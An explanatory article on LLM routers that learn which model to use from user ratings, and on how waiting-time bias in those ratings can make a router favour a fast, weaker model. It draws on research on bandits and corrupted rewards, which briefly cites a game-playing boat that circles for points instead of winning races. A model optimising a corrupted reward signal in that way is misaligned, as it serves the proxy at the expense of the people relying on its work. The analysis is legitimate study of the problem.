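# Learning from biased user feedback: how ratings of waiting time mislead a model router

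## How a model router learns from user ratings

A model router chooses which of several AI models answers each request from an application. Many routers learn which model to choose from users' reactions to earlier answers, especially explicit ratings such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a score, or a vote between two answers. But a rating may reflect more than the answer's quality. If a thumbs-down partly reflects annoyance at the wait, a router that treats it as a judgement of the answer alone can come to choose a fast, weaker model over a slow, better one. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the router learns.

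Operators use routers because models differ in quality, price and speed. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of GPT-4, then a leading model, at \$24.70 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against \$0.24 for Mixtral 8x7B, a smaller open model. Sending every request to the expensive model wastes money on those the cheaper one could handle, but the cheaper one fails users on hard requests. Larger models and models that reason at length before replying also generally have higher latency, which means the user waits longer. LiteLLM, a vendor whose gateway software lets applications call many models in a common way, reports in LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* that routing saved one customer group of more than 450 users 51.1% of its costs over four months. That figure doesn't show whether those users got answers as good as before.

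Some systems ask a cheap model first and move to a more expensive one if the first answer looks poor. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that the cost and waiting time of every model called add up. A router in the usual sense instead picks its model before any model has answered.

### Learning once and learning in use

RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, is the standard early example of a router that learns once from a fixed dataset. It chooses between a strong model and a weak one. A predictor uses only the text of the request to estimate the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. The operator sets a threshold between 0 and 1, and the request goes to the strong model if the probability reaches the threshold and to the weak model otherwise. A higher threshold saves more money because fewer requests go to the strong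 model.

The training data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 of these votes. Any given pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1% of them, so they grouped the models into ten tiers by their standing on the site's leaderboard. They then treated every vote between a model in the top two tiers and one in the third as a comparison between a strong model and a weak one.

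Ong and colleagues then measured what share of requests had to go to GPT-4 for the router to recover half of the quality gap between GPT-4 and Mixtral. Random assignment needs about 50%. One of their routers needed only 25% on MT Bench, which consists of open-ended questions whose answers another AI model grades. The same router needed 45% on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and 54% on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K result is slightly worse than random assignment. Ong and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how little the MMLU and GSM8K questions resemble the prompts that people type into Chatbot Arena. When they added roughly 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, the share needed on MMLU fell to 35%. These are checked answers, meaning that a known solution, an expert or a test grades them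 independently of any user's rating. They improved the router's MMLU result more than tens of thousands of votes had, though it helped that the added questions came from the same collection as the test.

A router that has stopped learning can still be useful after the models change. Ong and colleagues tested their routers on two new pairs of models without retraining, and the best routers still needed only about half as many calls to the strong model as random assignment did to recover 80% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. But requests change too, and Chiang and colleagues give both kinds of change as reasons to prefer a router that keeps learning in use. The drawback is that real users get worse answers while the router is still finding the right model. Lo, who presents a LiteLLM router pretrained on graded answers in *Introducing AutoRouter Heuristic v2*, remarks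 that a router learning from live traffic loses a few rounds on the wrong model before it finds the right one.

### The bandit problem

A deeper difficulty with learning in use is that the router gets feedback only on the model it picked. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, meaning a repeated choice among options in which the chooser sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing a row of them learns how well each machine pays only by playing it.

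For a router, one round goes as follows. A request arrives. The router picks one model, and the user sees that model's answer and no other. The user may react, or may simply carry on. If there is a reaction, the router turns it into a number, say 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and updates its estimate for the model that answered. With a plain running average, the update is:

new estimate = old estimate + (rating − old estimate) / n

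Here n is the number of ratings the model has received, including the latest. If a model has eight thumbs-up out of ten, its estimate is 0.80. An eleventh rating, a thumbs-down, lowers the estimate to 0.80 − 0.80/11, or about 0.73. The estimates for all other models stay the same, even if one of them would have given this user a far better answer.

Most practical routers also consider the topic of each request, since a model can be good at translation and poor at code. This makes routing a contextual bandit problem. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues) frames it this way because nobody running a real service knows in advance which model suits which request.

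A router can apparently overcome the handicap of seeing only one model's result per question. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router on benchmark records that hold every model's result on every question, but hid all results except that of the model the router picked. The router's reward was the answer's score minus a charge for its cost, and the operator can change how much each counts. On five kinds of task it had trained on, the router scored 73.6% on average, compared with 70.9% for always calling the largest model and 65.4% for the better of two rival routers trained on the full records. On three tasks it had not trained on, it scored 66.1%, compared with 64.5% for the largest model. Its average cost per request over all the tasks was about a seventh of the largest model's.

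The scores in the experiment, though, came from matching answers to known solutions or, for open-ended tasks, from GPT-4's grades, so the experiment is not evidence about user ratings. Wei and colleagues hid most of the results from their router, but users' impatience had not affected the ones it saw.

### Four ways to choose

The router receives ratings only for the models it chooses, so each choice affects both the answer a user gets and what the router can learn. Exploitation is choosing the model that looks best on current evidence, and exploration is choosing a model to learn more about it. A user whose request goes to a model of uncertain quality may get a poor answer, but sending the request to the apparent best model provides no information about the others. Four rules for balancing exploration and exploitation are common.

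**Greedy choice** always picks the model with the highest estimate and never explores on purpose. A good model whose first few ratings happen to be low can drop out permanently, because it gets no more requests and so no new ratings to raise its estimate.

**Epsilon-greedy** usually follows the greedy rule, but with a small probability, epsilon, it picks a model at random. If epsilon is 0.05, 5% of requests go to a randomly chosen model. *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the random share is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of requests so far. In its simplest setting, the share is 10% at the ten-thousandth request and about 3% at the millionth. For the other requests, the router weighs predicted satisfaction against price, whereas a purely greedy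 rule uses only predicted satisfaction.

**Upper confidence bound** adds an uncertainty bonus to each model's estimated rating and picks the model with the highest total. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of ratings the model has received. After 1,000 rounds, a model with 500 ratings gets a bonus of about 0.17, while a model with only 10 gets about 1.18, which is enough for the router to try it again. As a model collects more ratings, its bonus shrinks and its selection depends more on its estimated rating.

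**Thompson sampling** keeps a range of plausible values for each model's success rate instead of a single estimate. For every request, it draws one value at random from each model's range and picks the model with the highest draw. A model with three thumbs-up out of four ratings has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes very high and the router picks it. A model with 300 out of 400 has the same average but a narrow range, so its draws are nearly always close to 0.75. vLLM Semantic Router's *Thompson Sampling Selection* uses this method to choose among language models.

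These rules differ in how much they explore and how they allocate that exploration. They all treat the user's reaction as the payoff, and none includes a term for how closely that reaction tracks the quality of the answer.

### What a reaction can show

A user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down with one click, and it applies to one answer. It can show that something about the exchange pleased or displeased the user, but not what that was or how another model would have done. Ratings also depend on the request. Hard questions draw more complaints whichever model answers, so a strong model that gets the hard questions may end up with a lower average rating than a weaker one.

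Votes between two answers remove that last problem, because both models answer the same request. Chiang and colleagues also use votes because people can say with more confidence that one answer beats another than that it deserves a given mark out of ten. They assume that each answer has a hidden value to the user, and that the probability of a vote for answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two values. Equal values give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. The router learns the values from the votes. This method needs two answers per request instead of one, and because a vote only compares the answers, one still wins when both are wrong. The hidden value also reflects more than the answer itself, since Chiang and colleagues define it as a balance of user satisfaction and a score for the model, which can include cost and latency.

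Since few users rate answers, some routers also learn from users' behaviour, which is less direct evidence than a rating. A thank-you suggests that the user was satisfied, but some people thank by habit, and users may give thanks for an answer with errors they have not noticed. A retry or a rephrased question suggests that the first answer fell short, but the first question may have been vague, or the user may have given up on a slow reply. Switching to another model, which OpenAI has named as a signal for ChatGPT's router, shows dissatisfaction more clearly because the user has chosen an alternative. It does not show whether the user wanted a better answer or a faster one, or whether the second model did better.

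Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, make the most careful, though modest, case for behavioural evidence. They scan conversations between users and AI agents for thanks, rephrasing, requests for a human, repeated tool calls and similar signs, to find the conversations a developer should read. Three annotators, who did not know how each conversation had been selected, judged 82% of these conversations informative, compared with 54% of those selected at random and 74% of those selected for length. A language model simulated the users, and it may well thank and complain differently from people.

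Chen and colleagues stress that their signals are not quality scores. A terse reply may suit an expert but frustrate a beginner, and an agent can keep a conversation friendly while failing completely at the task. They also exclude signals such as service failures and rate limits from training, arguing that these events do not reflect the agent's decisions and can create false correlations. A delay caused by a busy server seems to belong in the same group, but if it makes the user curt or leads them to leave, it is recorded as dissatisfaction, which this exclusion does not cover.

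### A router that learns from thanks

Chen and colleagues proposed using the signals to decide which conversations to read. LiteLLM, which cites *Signals* as the inspiration for its adaptive router, makes the bolder choice of using them as rewards for deciding which model to use. In the example in LiteLLM's *[BETA] Adaptive Router*, a user asks for a short program, asks for an improvement, and then writes "perfect, that worked. thanks!" The router counts the last message as a sign of satisfaction and updates its estimates.

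The router sorts requests into seven types, including writing, factual lookup and code generation, and keeps a separate quality estimate for each model on each type. The operator first labels each model as budget, mid-range or top-tier. The router relies on these labels for about the first ten requests per model, and on user ratings after that. To choose a model, it weighs estimated quality against cost, by default 0.7 to 0.3.

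LiteLLM lists four limitations. The score does not include latency, so the router can still pick a slow model for its quality and cost. The router detects signals by matching word patterns, mostly in English, and no AI judge reads the answer. Each estimate has a cap of 200 observations and old observations do not yet lose weight over time, so a model's estimate still reflects its old results after its maker improves it. Once the router has picked a model for a session, it learns nothing from turns that other models serve in that session.

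The router's formula gives no credit for speed, but latency can still affect the score. The formula estimates quality from what users write, so if users thank a model less often after a long wait, its quality estimate falls. Whether users behave this way is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the router's design. An operator who looks up the router's current estimates sees only an average and a count of observations for each model, and cannot tell from these whether a low average reflects poor answers or long waits.

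*Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026) describes how LiteLLM merged adaptive routing into a broader router in July 2026. That router first sorts a request by difficulty, and can then use Thompson sampling among the models the operator has assigned to that level. It also credits feedback to the model that served the previous turn. This fixes a problem with attribution, because a user's thanks arrive one message late, when a different model may be serving. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router Feature History*, a later version fixed a fault in how the router keeps its starting estimates across restarts. Adaptive routing is now one of several options, and many of the newer ones evaluate the request in advance, without waiting for user feedback.

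### Why the router never sees the right answer

A running router usually cannot observe the actual quality of an answer, the ground truth, so it relies on all of these signals as substitutes. The user has seen only one answer and cannot compare it with those other models would have given. Often the user cannot judge even that answer. Chiang and colleagues observe that people may lack the means to verify a reply. People who ask because they do not know the answer are also poorly placed to notice a confident mistake. Most users give no feedback, and Woisetschläger and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of requests receive any.

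The router of Woisetschläger and colleagues has to keep a promised share of users satisfied. It keeps a running tally that rises when users are dissatisfied, and as the tally rises, the router favours more capable models for later requests. When a user gives no feedback, the router enters its own prediction of that user's satisfaction in the tally. The mathematical guarantee still holds if these predictions are accurate enough, and the router learns to make them from the few users who did respond.

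A router can learn from a small number of ratings if the rated answers resemble the unrated ones. Woisetschläger and colleagues show that their training method is unbiased when the chance of receiving feedback follows the same random pattern across all requests and models. That condition fails if users click mainly when something has annoyed them, because the router then uses ratings from dissatisfied users to predict how satisfied the others were. The method also allows an operator to buy more feedback by having an AI judge grade the answers. But feedback from users measures their satisfaction, and a correct answer that took forty seconds to arrive may not have satisfied them.

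## How the weaker model wins

An invented example with round numbers shows how honest ratings can lead a router to favour the weaker of two models.

### Two models and a wait

The router chooses between a fast model, F, which answers in 2 seconds, and a slow model, S, which takes 20. A model's quality is the fraction of its answers that are useful, which is 0.6 for F and 0.8 for S. After each answer, the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The chance of a thumbs-up is the model's quality minus 0.015 for each second of waiting beyond the first two.

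F therefore gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time. S takes 18 seconds longer to answer, which lowers its chance of a thumbs-up by 18 × 0.015 = 0.27, from 0.80 to 0.53. Out of 1,000 people whose requests go to S, 800 get a useful answer but only about 530 click thumbs-up. The router records only the clicks, so F appears seven percentage points better than S when it is twenty points worse. The 0.27 drop is latency bias, the part of a rating that comes from the wait and not from the answer.

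To put this generally, let q be a model's quality, w its wait and c the penalty per second. S falls behind F in the ratings when:

c × (w_S − w_F) > q_S − q_F

In words, the ranking flips when the penalty per second times the extra wait exceeds the quality gap. Here the gap is 0.20 and the extra wait is 18 seconds, so any penalty above 0.20/18, or about 0.011 per second, puts F on top. The threshold moves a good deal with the two gaps:

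| Quality lead of the slow model | Extra wait | Penalty per second that flips the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18 s | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | 60 s | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 18 s | 0.0028 |
| 0.05 | 60 s | 0.0008 |

Models that are close in quality but far apart in speed are the easiest to misrank. Latency bias can reverse the ranking of two models only if it is larger than the quality gap between them, so the quality lost by choosing the weaker model is smaller than the bias. In the example, a bias of 0.27 could not outweigh a quality lead of 0.30.

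A penalty below the threshold still makes S's lead harder to detect. At 0.010 per second, S gets a thumbs-up 62% of the time and stays ahead, but by two percentage points instead of twenty. It then takes about 4,800 ratings per model to put S two standard errors ahead, compared with about 40 without the penalty. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

The straight-line penalty is a simplification that would bring S's chance of a thumbs-up down to zero after about 55 seconds, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If waiting instead took away a fixed share of S's thumbs-up, S would fall behind once that share passed a quarter, since 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Latency bias can also favor slow models if users take a long wait as a sign of careful work, in which case a slow, weak model can overtake a fast, good one.

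In the example, nobody has decided how many useful answers to give up to save a second of waiting. The router has learned that tradeoff from users' irritation. Even if users care about waiting, that alone doesn't show that F deserves to win.

### More ratings make the router surer

Collecting more data makes things worse in the example, though it usually helps when an estimate is doubtful. With n ratings for each model, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.53 × 0.47/n), which shrinks as n grows, while F's apparent lead stays at 0.07.

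| Ratings per model | Standard error | F's lead in standard errors | Chance that S looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.070 | 1.0 | about 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 3.2 | about 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 10 | practically none |

A router with 100 ratings per model has about a one-in-six chance of ranking the models correctly, by luck. With 1,000 ratings per model, the chance is less than one in a thousand. The usual 95% confidence interval for F's lead runs from about 0.03 to 0.11 at 1,000 ratings and from about 0.06 to 0.08 at 10,000. F's quality is actually 0.20 lower than S's, so both intervals are far from the true difference. Averaging removes random error, which is as likely to raise a rating as to lower it, but it doesn't remove the effect of the extra 18 seconds that every one of S's users waits.

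The rules for balancing exploration and exploitation don't help either. By a rough calculation, a router that uses the upper confidence bound formula given earlier would send S about 1,400 of its first 10,000 requests (14%) but only about 5,000 of its first million (0.5%). The formula is designed to stop sending requests to the model with the lower average rating, which is S. A greedy router can also drop a good model after a few low early ratings, but that is a separate fault, which exploration can repair.

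Mathematicians measure the loss as regret, the total reward given up by not picking the best option every time. For a good bandit rule, regret grows ever more slowly, because mistakes become rarer as evidence comes in. Regret that keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear, and it means the rule is not learning what it needs to. The router's regret in the example levels off when measured in ratings, but it is linear when measured in useful answers, growing by nearly 0.20 per request once F has almost all the traffic.

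### Rising ratings, falling quality

An operator who watches the average rating will see an improvement. Suppose that all requests went to S at first and that the router gradually moves them to F:

| Share of requests sent to F | Average rating | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.530 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.565 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.597 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.60 |

For every 1,000 requests, the full move brings 70 more thumbs-up and 200 fewer useful answers. The average wait drops from 20 seconds to 2, and the bill probably drops too. A controlled trial wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. If the operator gave half the users the new router, left the other half with S, and compared ratings, the new router would win by seven points.

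Some routers have safeguards that rely on the same assumption. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) describes a router that keeps costs low while holding user satisfaction at a set level, which the paper also calls a quality constraint. The router treats a positive reaction as meaning that the response met the user's requirements. If an operator applied this constraint to the example and required 55% satisfaction, F would pass and S would be excluded, even though S gives better answers.

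*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (2026) instead infers satisfaction from what users do next. A user who accepts none of the answers offered counts as dissatisfied. In the paper's model, requests wait in a queue, so some users of a real service like this might reject an answer because it came late.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal the error

An operator might hope to find the penalty in the ratings themselves and subtract it. If each model always takes the same time, that is impossible. Take F's 0.60 at two seconds as the reference point. The ratings then supply one more fact, S's average of 0.53, and the operator needs two unknown numbers from it, S's quality and the effect of each extra second. Many pairs fit:

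| S's quality | Effect of each extra second | S's average rating | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.015 | 0.53 | S |
| 0.71 | −0.010 | 0.53 | S |
| 0.60 | −0.0039 | 0.53 | neither |
| 0.53 | none | 0.53 | F |
| 0.44 | +0.005 | 0.53 | F |

Statisticians call this an identification problem. A million more ratings would estimate the 0.53 more precisely, but every row would remain as plausible as before. Adding a third model with its own fixed wait doesn't help, because it adds one more average rating and one more unknown, that model's quality.

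Reading the waiting penalty from the slope of a line through the models' average ratings gives the wrong answer if the slower models are also better, because the slope then mixes the effect of waiting with the difference in quality. With only F and S, the method attributes the whole difference in ratings to waiting and so assumes that the models are equally good. The rating drops by 0.07 over 18 seconds, or 0.0039 per second, and adding that back for S's extra wait gives S a corrected score of exactly 0.60, the same as F's. With more models, the line no longer passes through every point, but the problem remains.

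Asking users to vote between two answers doesn't remove the bias from waiting time if they see how long each answer took. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) shows mathematically that learning from votes takes no less data than learning from ratings when both are similarly biased and uncertain. According to the paper, it is reasonable to believe that people's votes are less biased in practice. That may be true for many biases, but for waiting time it presumably depends on whether the interface shows both answers at the same time.

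### Waits that vary with the request

Real models take longer on some requests than others, but the operator can't isolate the effect of waiting just by comparing ratings of S's quick and slow answers. Although the model is the same, harder requests often take longer and answers to them are more often wrong, so a difference in ratings may reflect errors as well as the wait.

Suppose that half of S's requests are easy, take 10 seconds and get a useful answer 90% of the time. The other half are hard, take 30 seconds and get a useful answer 70% of the time. S still averages 20 seconds per request and a useful-answer rate of 0.80. With the true penalty of 0.015 per second, easy requests get a thumbs-up 78% of the time and hard ones 28%. The operator sees a drop of 0.50 over 20 seconds and concludes that each second of waiting lowers the thumbs-up rate by 0.025. Correcting S's rating with that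 figure gives an estimated quality of 0.98.

The same method can also reverse a correct ranking. For example, users might not mind waiting at all, and S might really be the weaker model, with a quality of 0.63 on easy requests and 0.43 on hard ones. Its average rating would again be 0.53. The operator would find that ratings drop by 0.20 over 20 seconds, mistake this for a waiting penalty of 0.010 per second, and raise S's score to 0.71. The router would then favour S, which is slow and weak, even though the correction was meant to stop it from favouring a weak model for being fast.

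Models produce text one token at a time, so longer outputs take longer, and several studies link output length to difficulty. *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a test of logical reasoning, reports that output grows steadily with difficulty, and more steeply for models that reason at length than for ordinary chat models. *SCoRE* (2025), a test of commonsense reasoning, reports a similar result for DeepSeek's reasoning model, and also finds that among equally difficult questions, the model's correct answers were shorter on average than its wrong ones. Sorting requests by difficulty before comparing waits would therefore not remove the problem, because longer waits would still tend to come with worse answers.

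The link isn't universal. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), responses to questions that the models usually got right were mostly short, but responses to questions they never got right varied widely in length. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) finds the opposite pattern for some models. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed, it used about 102,000 tokens on problems at the easiest level and 74,000 at the hardest. The paper's simplest explanation is that models give up on lines of reasoning sooner when problems are hard. These are research-style mathematics problems, unlike most of what a router handles. Still, an operator can't be sure whether the estimated penalty is too high or too low. If S behaved this way and took 10 seconds over its hard requests and 30 over its easy ones, the operator's comparison would give a penalty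 of only 0.005, a third of the true value.

Some delays come from busy servers and have nothing to do with the difficulty of the request. These delays are better evidence of how waiting affects ratings, but servers are busiest at particular hours, when the mix of users and requests is also different. To separate the effect of waiting from the effects of everything that varies with it, the operator has to delay answers at random.

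### Learning from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses the general form of the problem in the two-model example. A learning agent moves between states, each with a true reward, but sees only an observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the state and its true reward. The paper measures the agent's regret in true reward. For the router, a state is the choice of a particular model, the true reward is the quality of that model's answers, and the observed reward is the model's average rating.

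Their impossibility result assumes that any true rewards and any corruption are possible. Every learning rule then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible rule. The proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same.

In the example's mirror world, F has a quality of 0.40 and S has a quality of 0.20, so F is now the better model. The ratings stay at 0.60 for F and 0.53 for S, so a router can't distinguish the two worlds and behaves the same way in both. Always picking F loses 0.20 per request in the original world and nothing in the mirror world. Always picking S reverses these losses. Picking each model with equal probability loses 0.10 per request on average in either world. No rule can guarantee a loss below 0.10, which is half the worst possible loss, as the theorem states.

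Everitt and colleagues don't find this result surprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true reward. An operator usually knows something about how the ratings are biased. If the only bias is a penalty for waiting, the ratings can't overstate a model's quality, so the mirror world, where they overstate both models, is impossible. But every pair in the identification table with a penalty of zero or more remains possible.

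The next theorem from Everitt and colleagues assumes conditions that make the agent's task much easier. Only a limited number of states may be corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and states with high true reward are plentiful. The theorem covers an agent that maximises observed reward and a more careful one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. If at least two states may be corrupt, in some environments both agents still come close to the worst possible regret. With 25 such states, the average loss is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. The careful agent fails because nothing it observes distinguishes the corrupt states from the others.

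A router designed to account for latency bias but given only ratings would be in a similar position. It could assign a probability to each row of the identification table, but every row predicts the same ratings, so no rating would change the rows' relative probabilities. Its final choice would depend on the probabilities its designer gave it at the start.

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the failure with an agent moving around a small grid. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was actually worth 0, and between one and four good tiles were worth 0.9. A standard learning agent that made a random move 10% of the time ended up with an average observed reward of about 0.92 but a true reward of at most 0.03. They also tried an agent that picked at random among tiles whose observed reward passed a threshold and then stayed there. With four good tiles, its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77,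 depending on the threshold, though results varied widely from run to run. With one good tile, the average was at most 0.38. A router that applied this method to the example with a threshold of 0.50 would pick S half the time, for an expected quality of 0.70. If a dozen weak models also passed the threshold, it would usually pick one of them.

Everitt and colleagues consider assuming that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount. They reject this because their examples involve enormous errors, such as a game-playing boat that circles for points and loses every race. The assumption may suit routers better, since latency bias may well be smaller. If an operator knew that waiting could lower S's rating by at most 0.05, S's quality could be no higher than 0.58, and F's lead would be real. So even a rough upper limit on the bias can settle a comparison, provided the limit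 comes from somewhere other than the ratings.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check a corrupt reading against. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a vantage point known to be free of corruption or from enough vantage points for a majority vote to be reliable, which means more than 2q if up to q of them may be corrupt. More user ratings of S would not add vantage points, because every user who rates S has waited for it. A judgement from someone who reads S's answer without having waited for it would provide a cross-check.

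Knowing the structure of the bias can also help. In *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022) study choices whose true value is a weighted sum of known features, but whose feedback also contains a bias that depends on a known attribute of the choice. Their algorithm estimates the bias and corrects for it. In the worst case, its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds, compared with about √T for similar problems without bias. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000. A router could use this approach only if different models shared features that predict their quality, because it could then compare models with similar features and different waits. F and S share no such features, so the router would still face the identification problem.

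### When the bias grows with use

The penalty in the example stays the same whatever the router does. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, ICML 2025) instead studies a bias that changes with the chooser's past decisions. Its motivating case is hiring. People tend to favour candidates who resemble them, and recruits later join the hiring committee, so each hire strengthens the bias towards similar candidates.

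In the paper's model, the average feedback on an option is its true value multiplied by a weight. The weight rises with the share of past choices that went to that option, and in the simplest version it equals that share. Choosing an option therefore makes it look better and the others slightly worse, though the true values never change. A starting bias can favour any option.

Faw and colleagues prove that the upper confidence bound rule can suffer linear regret here. In their proof, the better option has a true value of 0.9 and the worse one 0.8. Once the number of rounds n reaches 16,207, the expected regret is at least 0.098n. Each wrong choice adds 0.1 to the regret, so the rule must pick the worse option at least 98% of the time on average. The proof uses an extreme starting bias, equivalent to the committee having already chosen the worse option about two million times and the better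 one ten times. Their simulations used milder conditions, with true values of 0.6 and 0.4 and at most 200 imagined past choices of the worse option. When the starting bias strongly favoured the worse option, three standard rules became more likely than not to choose it most of the time.

Learning is still difficult when the bias is known exactly. The learner could divide each piece of feedback by its weight to get the right value on average, but this also magnifies the noise. For an option with 1% of past choices, the division multiplies the variance of the feedback by 10,000. Faw and colleagues prove that even with exact knowledge of the bias, any reliable learning rule needs considerably more trials than it would without the bias.

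Their remedy gives every option the same number of turns in each round. The learner then drops any option whose average trails the leader's by more than a set margin, and halves the margin for the next round. Equal turns keep the weights nearly equal, so the options stay in the right order. Over a long enough run, this method comes close to the best possible regret without any information about the bias.

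That remedy would not help S. Equal turns cancel a bias that depends on how often the router picks each model, but S takes 20 seconds however often the router picks it. The procedure's margin halves each round, from 1/2 in the first to 1/16, or 0.0625, in the fourth. S trails by 0.07, which exceeds that margin, so the learner would drop it then.

A router's latency bias could still change in use. Users who get most of their answers in two seconds may become less patient with the rare one that takes twenty, which would strengthen the bias against S as its share fell, much as in the hiring model. But as requests moved away from S, its servers would become less congested, its answers would arrive sooner and its ratings would recover.

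### Models that draw feedback at different rates

So far we have assumed that every user leaves a rating. In practice few do, and the share may differ between models. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) study this for systems that recommend content. In their model, each option has its own feedback rate, the chance that the learner sees any reaction after choosing it. They assume that the reactions are accurate and that the platform's goals are exactly those of its users.

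Even then, an option's feedback rate affects how often the learner picks it, and the direction depends on the algorithm. One method that Dai and colleagues analyse repeats a choice until a reaction arrives. If users rated 5% of F's answers and 2% of S's, this method would send F about 20 requests per rating and S about 50. Another method works in blocks of fixed length, so the feedback rate has almost no effect on how often it picks an option. A third uses longer blocks for options with higher feedback rates, which favours them. In 100 simulated problems with 100 options each, the three algorithms that Dai and colleagues tested tended to pick options with low feedback rates somewhat more often, with average correlations between −0.23 and −0.33.

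All these methods still find the best option in the long run, but Dai and colleagues assume that whether a user reacts does not depend on how good the option was on that occasion. A long wait could easily break that assumption. Some users will have switched to another window by the time S replies, and if the answer is good they may use it without rating it. Users who waited 20 seconds for a useless answer have more reason to rate it.

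F can come out ahead of S even when nobody marks an answer down for being slow and every rating correctly reports whether the answer was useful. In this version of the example, 4% of F's users leave a rating whether or not the answer helped, so F's average is 0.60. For S, 2% of users who get a useful answer leave a rating, compared with 6% of those who get a useless one. Out of 10,000 requests to S, 8,000 useful answers bring 160 thumbs-up and 2,000 useless ones bring 120 thumbs-down, so S's average is 160/280, or 0.57.

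## Measuring how waiting changes ratings

In the two-model example, users gave the slow model fewer thumbs-up for each extra second they waited. Researchers can test whether real users behave this way by giving people answers from a single model and varying only the wait. In several experiments so far, people rated slower answers lower, but in the one closest to an ordinary AI assistant, they rated them slightly higher.

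### Slower answers that seemed more thoughtful

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 American adults to complete three tasks with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. Some people created things, such as a slogan, and others worked on advice, such as a reply to a friend who wants to quit a job. The assistant showed the first word of each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and each person had the same delay throughout. The rest of the text then appeared at 25 tokens per second in every group, so a 500-token answer took another 20 seconds to finish. During the initial delay, people saw a pulsing cursor but no message such as "thinking".

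Afterwards, the participants rated the answers on seven scales, each from 1 to 7. The 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76) than the 9-second group (6.09) or the 20-second group (6.11) did. It also rated them as less useful (6.19) than the 9-second group did (6.44). The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from those of either other group.

These gaps are small, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person. Delay had no detectable effect on the other five scales, which covered clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trust and whether the answers met expectations. Testing seven scales also makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear by chance. A common correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007 here. The result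 for thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is right at that threshold and the result for usefulness (p = 0.028) is above it, so the evidence on usefulness is weak.

The participants' comments suggest why a wait might raise ratings. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 45% said that it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only 7% called it frustrating or disruptive. Another 14% suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits. Tan and colleagues connect the higher ratings to the effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by apparent effort.

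Participants behaved much the same whether they waited 2 seconds or 20, sending about as many prompts and copying text about as often. This is mildly reassuring for routers that use retries as negative feedback, but only 16 of the 240 participants ever asked the assistant to regenerate an answer, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a change in retries.

The participants were paid and had no deadline, which probably made them patient. More importantly for a router, each participant had the same delay on every answer. Someone who always waits 20 seconds has no faster answer in the same session for comparison, whereas the user of a routed product may get one answer in 2 seconds and the next in 20.

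### When people meet several speeds

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025) exposed each person to several delays. Their 54 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and spoke with nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. One language model wrote all the characters' replies, which came after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. The researchers rotated the delays among the characters so no character was always the slow one.

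In conversations where the character stood silently during the wait, participants rated the characters lower at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5 seconds on competence, overall impression, engagement and willingness to talk to them again. Between 1.5 and 4 seconds, only the ratings of speed differed reliably. When participants later named the characters they had liked most and least, 31 of the 54 chose a 1.5-second character as their favorite, and 33 chose a 6.5-second character as their least favorite. If speed had made no difference, each count would have been around 18.

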